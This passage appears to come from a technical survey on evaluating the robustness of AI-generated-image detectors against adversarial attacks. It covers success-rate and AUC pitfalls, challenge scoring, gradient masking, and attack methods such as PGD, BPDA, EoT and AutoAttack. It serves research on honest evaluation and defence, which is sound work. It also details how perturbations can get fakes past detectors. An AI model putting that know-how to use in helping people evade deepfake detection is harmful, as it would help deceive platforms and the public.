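Counting only previously caught fakes avoids this, but the success rate may then rest on very few images. Hashmi and colleagues attacked 1,000 fakes with PGD at 8/255. The detectors UFD and FatFormer each caught one fake before the attack and missed it afterwards, so the success rate was 100% for each. The detector D3 caught 736 fakes before the attack and 24 after it, a success rate of 96.7%, which is much stronger evidence of what the attack can do. Readers can see the difference because Hashmi and colleagues print the counts next to the percentages. Every evaluation should report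 the number of fakes tested, the number caught before the attack and the number caught after it.

The relative drop in AUC is on a different scale. A detector whose AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.5, which is chance, has lost 47%, so the 58% in the table means that the detector is worse than chance. The figure also depends on the starting point. On the RAID images at 16/255, the detector DDD lost 25% of its AUC and Effort lost 20%, but DDD ended at 0.67 and Effort at 0.56. Choosing the detector with the lower success rate would therefore mean choosing Effort, which performs worse under attack. The figure can also be negative. One perturbation that Eddoubi and colleagues computed on Cavia's patch-based detector raised the AUC of a CLIP detector, giving a success rate of −4.5%.

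### What an attacked AUC means

An attacked AUC depends on whether the tester perturbed only the fakes or the real images too. In the earlier example, three fakes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three real images score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, for an AUC of 0.89. Suppose an attack can move any score by up to 0.45. If it lowers only the fakes' scores, they fall to 0.45, 0.25 and 0, and a fake outscores a real image in four of the nine pairs, for an AUC of 0.44. If, with the same limit, it also raises the real images' scores, they rise to 0.95, 0.65 and 0.55, and the AUC is 0.

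Demchenko and colleagues perturbed only fake images, while Eddoubi and colleagues perturbed both real and fake ones, so their AUCs are not comparable. Perturbing both is realistic only for a platform that also faces people trying to discredit real images.

An AUC of 0 is worse than 0.5, at which the detector ranks fakes above real images no more often than chance. At 0, every fake scores below every real image, so any threshold low enough to catch one fake also flags all the real images. Reversing the labels would work only if attackers had altered every image, because it would mislabel nearly all the unaltered ones.

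### Catching fakes at a fixed false positive rate

The AUC can stay high while a detector labels many fakes as real. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, attacked a CLIP-based detector with perturbations of up to 16/255, confined to a strip at the bottom of the image, where a meme's caption might go. They used expectation over transformation so that the perturbation would survive resizing, compression and screenshots. The AUC fell only from 0.997 to 0.938, but the share of fakes labelled real rose from 1.0% to 35.6% (95% confidence interval 28.9% to 42.2%). As with minimum-distortion attacks, the fakes labelled real typically still scored higher than most real images.

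Budhkar and colleagues also report that, under the same kind of attack, 78% of fakes passed and accuracy was 88.5%. These figures can't both be right on a balanced test set, because a detector that misses 78% of the fakes is at most 61% accurate. The 35.6% figure is consistent with its reported accuracy of 82.0%, so it is safer to use.

Miyachi and Uys measured their own commercial detector on RAID in several ways. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on fake images and the accuracy on real images.

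| Budget | AUC | TPR at an FPR of 1% | Balanced accuracy, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.969 | 71.0% | 88.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.894 | 43.6% | 76.4% |
| 16/255 | 0.821 | 26.1% | 68.8% |
| 32/255 | 0.695 | 11.4% | 60.5% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the AUC is 8% lower than without an attack, but the detector catches 39% fewer fakes at a 1% FPR. A moderator who can tolerate only a few false alarms would notice the drop in fakes caught much more. The company has an interest in good results but published these unflattering ones. RAID's transfer attacks are weaker than a direct attack on the detector would be.

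If an attack changes only fakes, the real images keep their scores, so the threshold that gave an FPR of 1% still does. If it also changes real images, many of them score higher, and keeping the FPR at 1% requires a higher threshold. RAID perturbs both classes, so each row in the table has a different threshold at 1%. A real operator could find those thresholds only with correctly labelled images attacked at the right budget. It is more realistic to fix the threshold on unattacked images and report both the TPR and the FPR after the attack.

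An operator who expects attacks can choose a stricter threshold in advance. Hashmi and colleagues do this for a system that certifies an image as authentic only if a generator can't reproduce it well. They set one threshold for ordinary use and another for use under attack, each meant to limit false positives to 1%. Here a false positive is a fake that the system certifies as real, the reverse of the usual meaning. Setting a stricter threshold is legitimate as long as the tester chooses it on separate images and also applies it to unattacked images, to show how many authentic ones it fails to certify. The threshold protects only against attacks no stronger than the one used to set it.

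Changing the threshold can also make a detector look more robust. *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations*, a 2025 paper on a detector trained on manipulated images, reports accuracy on images with added film grain of about 94.2% at the default threshold and 98.75% at what the paper calls the global operating point. The second figure means 11 fewer mistakes on the 240 test images. Because the two figures come from different thresholds, the improvement can't all be attributed to the training.

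Some papers report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real images it flags. Few operators would use that threshold when fakes are rare. For that case, *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* recommends the area under the curve of precision against TPR. Precision is higher on a balanced test set than it would be where fakes are rare, so an evaluation has to state the proportion of fakes in its test set.

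Calibration also matters if human reviewers see the scores. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a detector's confidence and its accuracy. For Miyachi and Uys's detector, this error rose from 0.092 without an attack to 0.217 under an attack at 32/255, so a reviewer who trusted its confidence would be misled more often.

### Counts and rates in the ImageCLEF task

Kim and colleagues' entry in the detection half of the ImageCLEF task did badly on real images because they chose a threshold by counting images instead of comparing rates. Their system ran two detectors and labelled an image fake if either score was above 0.5. They then added a rule that also labelled an image fake if both scores were above a much lower threshold, and tried several values for that threshold on 5,000 fake and 2,000 real images.

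| Lower threshold | Extra fakes caught | Extra false alarms | Net gain | Increase in TPR | Increase in FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 825 | 392 | 433 | 16.5 points | 19.6 points |
| 0.06 | 578 | 173 | 405 | 11.6 points | 8.7 points |
| 0.10 | 356 | 94 | 262 | 7.1 points | 4.7 points |
| 0.30 | 74 | 13 | 61 | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |

They picked 0.04 because it had the largest net gain. But the calibration set had two and a half times as many fakes as real images, so the false alarms looked few next to the extra fakes caught. The rule flagged a larger share of the real images than of the fakes. In the official scoring, the system caught 99.4% of the organisers' fakes but correctly classified only 43% to 57% of the real images, which carried half the total weight.

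Kim and colleagues identified the mistake themselves and recommend the TPR, the FPR or balanced accuracy instead of net counts. On those measures, 0.06 is the best of the four values. It would still be a bad choice for a platform where 1% of images are fake, because for every 10,000 images it would catch about 12 more fakes but raise about 860 more false alarms.

*MS-GAGA* (2025), which describes an attack built for the AADD challenge, defines its "misclassification rate" as the number of times an image fools the detector. This is a count rather than a rate, so a larger test set will increase it even if the attack is no better.

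### The worst case for each image

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a detector still labels correctly when an attacker may make any change within the budget. For fakes, it equals the accuracy before the attack multiplied by the share of detected fakes that are still detected after it. In the worked case, that is 0.90 × 0.20, or 18%. An evaluation should report a separate figure for real images, because a detector that labels everything real is 50% accurate on a balanced set but detects no fakes.

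Nobody can try every possible change to an image, so testers estimate robust accuracy by running several attacks. They should count an image as correct only if every attack fails on it. Suppose two attacks each fool a detector on 60% of fakes. Robust accuracy on those fakes is 40% if both attacks succeed on the same ones, 16% if their successes are unrelated, and 0% if the second attack succeeds on every fake that the first one missed. The average success rate is 60% in all three cases.

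Averaging across attacks can make a detector look much safer than it is. Serrano and colleagues retrained SPSL, one of their frequency-based detectors, on images attacked with PGD. When attacks were then computed on a detector with the same architecture, PGD fooled the retrained detector 0.14% of the time, FGSM 42.7% and FPBA 35.7%, an average of 26%. An attacker who tried all three on each image would succeed on at least 42.7% of images, and on as many as 78.5% if no two attacks succeed on the same image. The study's main tables give averages over attacks and detectors, but not the per-image results needed to calculate the exact rate.

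The worst case per image applies to an attacker who can check which version worked, as anyone with the detector's weights can. For a transfer attacker without feedback, it is an upper bound, as is the 64.5% in Mamede and colleagues' study.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to the size of the perturbation. For each image, they run a pool of minimum-distortion attacks and keep the smallest successful perturbation. They then look for a combination of attacks that comes close to this result with less computation. On 13 held-out object classifiers, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 under the ℓ2 norm and 10 under the ℓ∞ norm. The margin under ℓ∞ was small because AutoAttack alone already scored over 98% on their index of how close an attack comes to the best known result. Deepfake studies mostly use ℓ∞ budgets, so AutoAttack's gradient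 attacks are still a reasonable place to start.

### Results across budgets

A single budget can also mislead. If $d(x)$ is the smallest perturbation that fools the detector on image $x$, robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ over $n$ images is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\big[d(x) > \varepsilon\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An image that the detector got wrong from the start has $d(x) = 0$.

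In an invented example with two detectors and ten fakes, the smallest successful perturbations for detector A are 0, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 brightness steps. For detector B, they are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12.

| Budget in brightness steps | Fakes A still catches | Fakes B still catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 |

A is better at 2 steps and B is better at 8, so the choice of budget could make either one look stronger. Scionis and colleagues found that this happens with real models. They ranked 30 object classifiers trained to resist attacks, then changed the budget. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 classifiers of small images moved by at least five places. Swaps beyond the usual budget were rarer under ℓ∞, where they found only one pair.

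To summarize a model in one number without choosing a budget, evaluators can divide the area under its curve of performance against attack budget by the area for an imaginary model that matches the best real model on each image. The result depends on which models are in the comparison, so adding a strong new model can lower the other models' scores. Publishing the curve itself avoids this problem and lets operators read off the result at the budget they care about.

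The median smallest perturbation is a common summary, and it is 4 steps for both detectors here. It doesn't show that three of the fakes B catches can evade B after changes of one or two steps. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), which proposes searching for a model's weakest cases by planting samples in its training data, makes the same objection to robust accuracy. A model that is 90% accurate at 4/255 may fail on the other 10% at a far smaller budget. Reporting a low percentile next to the median would help, as would stating whether the median includes the fakes that the detector missed before the attack. Leaving them out keeps A's median at 4 steps but raises B's to 7, which makes B look more robust because it missed more fakes before the attack.

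*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image. A fixed-budget attack would normally need a separate run for each point on the curve, so its checklist suggests a binary search over the budget for each image.

### What a defence costs and what it gains

A detector that labels every image fake has 100% robust accuracy on fakes but is useless. A report on a defence therefore has to include the loss of accuracy on unattacked images, preferably as the change in TPR at the same low FPR. Serrano and colleagues report the change in AUC. Training on attacked images from all their attacks and detectors lowered AUC from 95.4% to 94.3% on FaceForensics++ and raised it from 79.8% to 82.9% on Celeb-DF-V2. These changes are small, but the TPR at an FPR of 1% could change a good deal even if the AUC stayed steady.

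To measure the gain, they use the attack mitigation rate (AMR), the relative reduction in attack success after adversarial training (AT):

$$\text{AMR} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{orig}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{AT}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{orig}}}.$$

A defence that cuts an attack's success rate from 80% to 40% has an AMR of 50%, and so does one that cuts it from 2% to 1%. The first still lets 40% of fakes through, while the second counters an attack that rarely succeeded without it. A negative AMR means that the defence increased the attack's success rate.

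The average of this rate can be positive even when a defence increases average attack success. When Serrano and colleagues trained on PGD images and tested on Celeb-DF-V2 with the same architecture on both sides, average attack success rose from 53% to 58.4%, but they report an AMR of +10.3%. This is probably because they calculated a rate for each detector and attack, then averaged the rates. For example, if one attack's success falls from 20% to 10% and another's rises from 80% to 95%, average success rises from 50% to 52.5%, but the mitigation rates are +50% and −19%, which average to +16%.

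The success rates before and after a defence should also cover the same attacks. Serrano and colleagues write that PGD training cut attack success from 99.6% to 20.2% when attacker and defender shared the data and architecture. However, the 99.6% is for PGD alone, while the 20.2% is an average over three attacks, which started at 85.7%. The defence still helped a great deal, but the drop was about 65 points instead of 79. Evaluations should report the success rates before and after, and use the relative figure only alongside them.

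### How much the picture changed

Because the perturbation budget is only a rough guide to what people notice, many papers also report image quality, usually with one of two measures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the original and the altered image. *DiffAttack* (2026), a study of attacks on face recognition, describes it as a product of terms for luminance, contrast and structure. In its usual form, the last two combine:

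$$\text{SSIM}(x,x') = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+c_2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a patch's mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance of the two patches. The constants keep the fractions stable and are normally 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images. Identical patches score 1.

The same perturbation budget can produce very different SSIM values. Brightening every pixel by 8 steps in a patch of mean brightness 120 gives an SSIM of 0.998. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 8 steps at random, the SSIM depends on the patch's texture. It drops to about 0.59 for a nearly smooth patch, like a clear sky, with a standard deviation of 4 steps, but stays at about 0.98 for a heavily textured patch with a standard deviation of 40. An attack can therefore get a high SSIM by concentrating its changes in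 textured areas such as hair or foliage.

The SSIM value also depends on the software settings. *MS-GAGA* used windows of 7 × 7 pixels and calculated SSIM on each colour channel separately. A different window size would change the value somewhat. A paper should state both the window size and how it treated the colour channels.

The other measure, LPIPS, is the distance between a pretrained neural network's internal responses to the two images, so a lower value means the images are more similar. The RAID images average 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. The standard deviation at 8/255 is 0.07, nearly as large as the mean, so some images changed far more than average.

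Eddoubi and colleagues warn that a high SSIM or a low LPIPS means only that measured distortion is low, not that people can't see the change, and they decline to call the RAID perturbations imperceptible. Showing that would take an experiment with human viewers, which Budhkar and colleagues acknowledge they didn't run either. A paper without such an experiment should report the distortion and leave out the word "imperceptible".

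### What the AADD-2025 score rewards

For every attacked image $k$ and each of the four classifiers $C_f$, an entry in the AADD-2025 challenge earned the image's SSIM if the classifier labelled it real and nothing otherwise:

$$\sum_{f=1}^{4}\sum_{k=1}^{1403} \text{SSIM}(I_k, I_k^{\text{adv}})\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[C_f(I_k^{\text{adv}}) = \text{real}\big].$$

The maximum score is 5,612 points. Multiplying the two quantities prevents an entry from winning by either destroying the image or submitting it unchanged.

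The most reliable way to score well is to fool the two classifiers that the organisers had released while distorting the images as little as possible. An entry that fooled both with every image, but never fooled either of the two hidden classifiers, would earn almost 2,806 points if its changes were tiny, which is more than the winning score of 2,740.

The third-placed team came close to that strategy. Göller, Graner and colleagues (2025), in *Team RoMa @ AADD-2025*, report fooling the released classifiers 98.6% and 98.0% of the time and the hidden ones 3.2% and 3.9% of the time. The hidden classifiers contributed 90 of their 2,679 points. They kept the perturbations small on the low-quality images, which were all 256 × 256 pixels, and averaged an SSIM of 0.997. They allowed stronger perturbations on the larger, high-quality images, hoping for better transfer, and averaged 0.869.

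The stronger perturbations probably lowered their score. If they had kept an SSIM of 0.997 on the larger images too, they would have earned about 0.25 points more per image from the released classifiers, whereas fooling the hidden classifiers on those images earned them about 0.09 points per image. A team that understood the formula would have had little reason to work on transfer, which the hidden classifiers were meant to test.

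Very different attacks can therefore get nearly equal scores. The winners, Pei and colleagues, had an average SSIM of 0.78 in their own test. If their submission was similar, its 2,740 points mean that each image fooled about 2.5 of the four classifiers on average, compared with 2.0 for Göller and colleagues' images. Seo and colleagues, who came second, reported the challenge score, the SSIM, and separate success rates for the released and hidden classifiers. From these, a reader can tell whether an entry scored well because its attack transferred to unfamiliar classifiers or because it barely changed the images.

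## How can a defence look robust while only hiding its gradients?

PGD can fail against a detector because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because many exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. The results table shows the same robust accuracy in both cases. The second case is called gradient masking, and it has misled many researchers about their own defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers that had been accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year and argued for robustness against white-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Under each paper's own threat model, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly.

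### A detector too confident to attack

Gradient masking can happen without any defence. The invented three-pixel detector has the logit $z = 0.10x_1 - 0.20x_2 + 0.05x_3 + 5.85$, which is 2 for the fake with pixels 120, 80 and 3. If a developer multiplies the whole formula by 10, every image keeps its label at a threshold of 0.5, because the logit keeps its sign, and a change of 7 brightness steps still flips the fake. But the fake's logit is now 20, and its exact score is about 0.999999998.

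A 32-bit number can't hold that value. The largest one below 1 is about 0.99999994, so the computer rounds the score to exactly 1. For a fake, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \big(f(x) - 1\big)\,w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the pixel's weight. With $f(x) = 1$, every entry is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD adds nothing at any step, and a test on such fakes would report a robust accuracy of 100%.

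An attack that lowers the logit instead of raising the loss doesn't have this problem, because the gradient of the logit is the list of weights, however confident the detector is. The table shows both attacks with a budget of 8 and a step size of 4, starting from the unaltered fake.

| | Cross-entropy loss | Logit as the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | 0, 0, 0 | 1.0, −2.0, 0.5 |
| Pixels after one step | 120, 80, 3 | 116, 84, 0 |
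| Pixels after two steps | 120, 80, 3 | 112, 88, 0 |
| Final score | 1 | 0.004 |

A random start makes the cross-entropy attack work again if it brings the logit below about 17, where the rounding stops. This happens easily with three pixels, but in an image with 150,528 values, random changes mostly cancel, so the logit hardly moves.

The rounding affects only one class. Computers store numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1, so a real image with a logit of −20 and a score of 0.000000002 keeps a usable gradient. A detector with a single output can therefore look robust only on fakes, or only on real images if its developer coded "real" as 1. A detector with two outputs stores the small probability as a separate number, so its gradient does not vanish until the gap between the logits is nearly 90.

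Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found zero gradients in undefended classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper, a two-class task like deepfake detection. One image had logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class, about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, was lost in floating-point arithmetic, so the gradient was zero. A similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 had a usable gradient. In a ResNet-20 trained on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles, all 1,000 test images had a zero gradient at the first PGD step. In a smaller network, the same was true of all 500 filled bubbles but none of the 500 blank ones.

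### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design, as distinct from masking that a network learns in training. They describe three mechanisms.

A gradient is shattered when it doesn't exist or is wrong. Rounding errors like the one above can cause this, and so can any processing step without a useful derivative, such as JPEG compression or thermometer encoding. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine methods, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes to the pixel leave the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero except at the few values where the row jumps, and there it doesn't exist.

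Random gradients come from defences that draw random numbers, for example to resize the image or switch off some of the network's units. The gradient from one draw is correct for that draw, but the system will use a different draw next time.

Gradients vanish or explode when a defence runs a network many times and feeds each output into the next pass, as many purifiers do. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by some factor at every pass. If each pass halves the gradient, after 150 passes it is too small for a 32-bit number to store, and if each pass doubles it, after 130 passes it is too large. Reconstruction-based detectors such as DIRE have the same structure, although they were not designed as defences.

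### A stand-in for the backward pass

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, deals with shattered gradients. An attack with BPDA repeats these steps:

1. Run the image through the complete system, including the defence, and keep the defence's output.
2. Compute the gradient of the detector at that output.
3. Pass the gradient back through a smooth function that resembles the defence, instead of the defence itself.
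4. Move the pixels along the sign of the result, project them back into the budget, and check the new image against the complete system.

Many defences, such as compression or denoising, return an image close to the one they received. The simplest stand-in is then the identity function, which changes nothing. If $g$ is the defence and $f$ the detector, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

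Suppose an operator protects the original three-pixel detector by rounding every pixel to the nearest multiple of 10. Ordinary PGD gets a zero gradient. BPDA with the identity function gives these results, again with a budget of 8 and a step size of 4:

| | Submitted pixels | Pixels after rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fake | 120, 80, 3 | 120, 80, 0 | 0.86 |
| After one step | 116, 84, 0 | 120, 80, 0 | 0.86 |
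| After two steps | 112, 88, 0 | 110, 90, 0 | 0.24 |

The first step has no measurable effect, which is one reason BPDA usually needs more steps than PGD. The second step flips the label. The defence makes the attack stronger, because rounding turns two changes of 8 into changes of 10. Without the defence, the same image would score 0.37.

An attacker should use the differentiable stand-in only in the backward pass. Using it in the forward pass too means attacking a different system, and Athalye and colleagues found that this made the attack useless against one defence and many times less effective against another.

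BPDA replaced the jumps in thermometer encoding with ramps. At a perturbation budget of about 8/255, the developers' own attack had left a classifier of small images 50% accurate, but BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0%. With adversarial training added, the developers had reported 80% accuracy, which BPDA reduced to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps nearly 50%, so the encoding made the model weaker, probably because the model had been trained against an attack that didn't work properly.

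### Averaging, a change of variables and attacks without gradients

Expectation over transformation (EoT) handles random gradients by averaging many draws at each step. Suppose the true gradient for a pixel is +1 and each draw adds a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. A single draw has the right sign 63% of the time, compared with 85% for the average of 10 draws and 97% for the average of 30.

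One of the nine papers proposed switching off units at random, but its developers tested this defence only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged 10 random draws per step and reduced its accuracy to 0% at a perturbation of about 8/255. Another paper randomly resized and padded the image, much like the resizing defence that Korgialas and colleagues tried on the AADD-2025 images. Its developers called an attack over a larger choice of patterns "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. EoT reduced this to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the classifier got it wrong in all ten runs. Anyone evaluating a randomised detector should set and state a similar rule, because the detector may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

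When gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can search over a different variable. Suppose a purifier replaces each picture with the nearest picture that a generator $G$ can make. The attacker writes the image as $x = G(z)$ and searches over $z$ for a picture close to the fake that the detector labels real. An ideal purifier would leave such a picture unchanged, so the gradient never has to pass through the purifier's many steps. This works in theory against Defense-GAN, a purifier of this kind, but the real Defense-GAN finds the nearest picture only approximately, and its errors disrupt the attack. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead and succeeded on 45% of images, the only partial break among the seven. BPDA worked better on PixelDefend, a purifier that rebuilds the image with a generative network, and cut the accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

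Attacks that don't use the target's gradients, such as Square Attack and transfer attacks, can work even when a defence hides them. They are usually weaker than a working white-box attack, so evaluators run them mainly as a check. Score-based attacks such as Square Attack need to use the logits, because if the score has rounded to exactly 1, small changes to the image don't alter it and the attack gets no more information than PGD does.

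### AutoAttack with only two classes

AutoAttack combines several of these remedies in one package. Croce and Hein chose four attacks with fixed settings, so that an evaluator has nothing to tune:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also aimed at nine wrong classes.
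- Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

The DLR loss is the part that guards against overconfident models. In its basic form it is

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{true}}}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}},$$

where $z_{\text{true}}$ is the logit of the true class, $z_{\text{wrong}}$ is the largest logit among the other classes, and $z_{\text{1st}}$ and $z_{\text{3rd}}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. With logits of 20, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, the loss is −19/20, or −0.95. If the developer multiplies all the logits by 10, it is −190/200, which is still −0.95. Inflating the logits therefore can't switch this loss off.

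AutoAttack's difference-of-logits-ratio loss divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, but a real-or-fake detector has only two. Dividing by the gap between those two would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified image, so its gradient would be zero. Mahmood and colleagues dropped the denominator and used the plain difference between the logits. The targeted attacks also have only one wrong class to aim at instead of the usual nine. For a deepfake detector, AutoAttack therefore becomes Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with the logit difference, FAB aimed at the other label, and Square Attack. If a paper says only "AutoAttack", readers can't tell which of these ran.

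Changing the loss made a large difference on the ballots. The table gives accuracy under Auto-PGD at several budgets. The "mixed" models had also trained on ambiguous marks.

| Model | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, mixed | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, mixed | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
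| ResNet-20, clear marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, mixed | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, mixed | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

The first ResNet-20 had no robustness at all, and the cross-entropy attack made it look more robust as the budget grew. The second did resist changes of up to 8/255, so its reported accuracy at small budgets was right even though its gradients were masked. Masking shows that a test was invalid, but it doesn't show that the model is weak. On VGG-16 at 16/255, the cross-entropy attack did very slightly better than the logit-difference attack, which is a reason to run both.

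### Warning signs and why they are signs

Athalye and colleagues list five patterns that an attack with working gradients shouldn't produce.

| Pattern in the results | Why a working attack wouldn't produce it |
|---|---|
| One gradient step fools more images than many steps | Many small steps can reach any point within the budget that one step can, so the longer search must be getting stuck |
| A black-box attack beats the white-box attack | A white-box attacker could run the black-box attack too |
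| Accuracy doesn't fall as the budget grows | Every change that fits a small budget also fits a larger one |
| An attack without a budget succeeds on fewer than 100% of images | The attacker may replace the fake with any picture, including a genuine photograph |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none | The gradient should point towards the most damaging changes, and random changes mostly cancel |

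For the last of these, they suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. The ballot classifiers show the third and fourth patterns in a single row of results. The developers of thermometer encoding reported the second pattern in their own paper without recognising it as evidence against their defence. Images computed on another model cut the accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

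These patterns can also come from too few attack steps or a programming error, so they are a reason to investigate further. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) reports results that look like gradient masking but attributes them to something else. The model attacked was a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in pulses, that detects objects in street scenes and other photographs. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255 cut its accuracy by 92.0% and removed 29.0% of its detections. Auto-PGD with 100 steps, the stronger attack, cut accuracy slightly less, by 89.4%, but removed 89.0% of the detections.

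Kang and Baek argue that the gradients were informative, partly because the attack removed more detections as the number of steps rose. The loss supports their argument, since it was the sum of the model's confidence over all its detections, and the stronger attack lowered it further. The attack didn't optimise accuracy. An evaluator who finds one of these patterns should therefore check the loss first. If more steps or a larger budget make the loss worse for the attacker, the search is failing. If only the reported measure behaves oddly, the attack may be optimising the wrong quantity. The pattern appeared in only one of the four pulse-based models they tested, so it gives little evidence of how common such false alarms are.

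### Six checks in order

Evaluators have known these signs for years but still miss them. Pintor and colleagues cite 13 defences that other researchers broke after guidelines on proper testing had been published, so they turned the advice into six measurements that software can make on each image.

| Check | What triggers it | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradient | The gradient is zero everywhere, or computing it gives an error | BPDA |
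| Unstable loss | Tiny random changes to the image move the loss by 10% or more on average | EoT |
| Discarded success | The attack fooled the model at some step but returned an image that doesn't | Keep the best image |
| Unfinished search | The last 10 steps still brought 1% or more of the total improvement | More steps or larger ones |
| Failed transfer | The image fools the model that the attack used but not the complete system | Put every part of the defence into the attack |
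| Stuck search | An attack without a budget fails | A different loss |

The checks are ordered to save computation. The evaluator makes the first two on a small random sample before running any attack, since a missing or random gradient would make the full run useless. A small sample is enough because even one flagged image requires a fix. The evaluator then attacks all the images and uses the next three checks to find which ones to attack again. If no check has raised a flag and the attack still fails, the evaluator tries it without a budget, again on a sample.

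To check for an unstable loss, the software draws 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 from the image and compares the loss at those points with the loss at the image itself. If the loss at the image is 0.50 and the nearby losses differ from it by 0.08 on average, the variation is 16%, which is over the limit.

The missing-gradient check would catch the overconfident three-pixel detector at once. The failed-transfer check covers attacks that leave out part of a detector, such as the PGD test of DIRE by Sun and colleagues, whose gradient skipped the reconstruction. Images that fooled the bare classifier but not DIRE would have triggered this check. But if the attack doesn't fool the simplified model either, the check misses the problem, and the evaluator has to notice from the code that a component is missing.

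### A detector whose accuracy rises under attack

Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, trained a ResNet-50 on images from Stable Diffusion and attacked it with FGSM and PGD. Under FGSM, its accuracy rose with the attack budget, from 44.7% at 0.01 to 48.2% at 0.03 and 50.9% at 0.05. Under PGD, accuracy was lower but also rose, from 35.5% to 40.3% and 40.6% at the same budgets. Accuracy that rises with the budget is one of the warning signs of hidden gradients.

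| Attack | Budget | Fakes caught, of 8,000 | Real images recognised, of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7,981 | 7,986 |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 531 | 6,622 |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 523 | 7,189 |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 520 | 7,620 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 63 | 5,609 |
| PGD | 0.03 | 7 | 6,438 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0 | 6,492 |

The whole rise comes from the real images. On fakes, the detector does slightly worse with every increase in budget, and PGD gets all 8,000 past it at the largest. Masked gradients therefore don't protect this detector against a forger. The budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 are also smaller than they look, because Yumlembam and colleagues normalised the images before attacking them. This stretches the scale, so the budgets allow changes of only about 0.6, 1.7 and 2.9 brightness steps.

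The results on real images can't be the worst case. PGD turned 2,391 real images into apparent fakes with a perturbation budget of 0.01, and all of those perturbations also fit within a budget of 0.05. At 0.05 it flipped only 1,508, so it missed at least 883 images that it could have flipped. Counting those as errors lowers the accuracy at 0.05 from the reported 40.6% to at most 35.1%.

The rise in accuracy has several possible causes. In a deep network, FGSM's single long step can overshoot the region where the gradient reliably predicts how the loss changes. This can happen without gradient masking, so rising accuracy is weaker evidence of masking for FGSM than for PGD. The PGD attack took ten steps, each a third of the budget, so its steps also became coarser as the budget grew.

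Yumlembam and colleagues suggest that the perturbations push images into a region that the detector associates with real photographs. This fits their finding that the same detector labelled 5,268 of 6,000 images from BigGAN, an unfamiliar generator, as real, so "real" may be its default label for anything unusual. But an attack on a real image is supposed to push it away from that region, so this explanation implies that the attack no longer pushed images in the intended direction at larger budgets.

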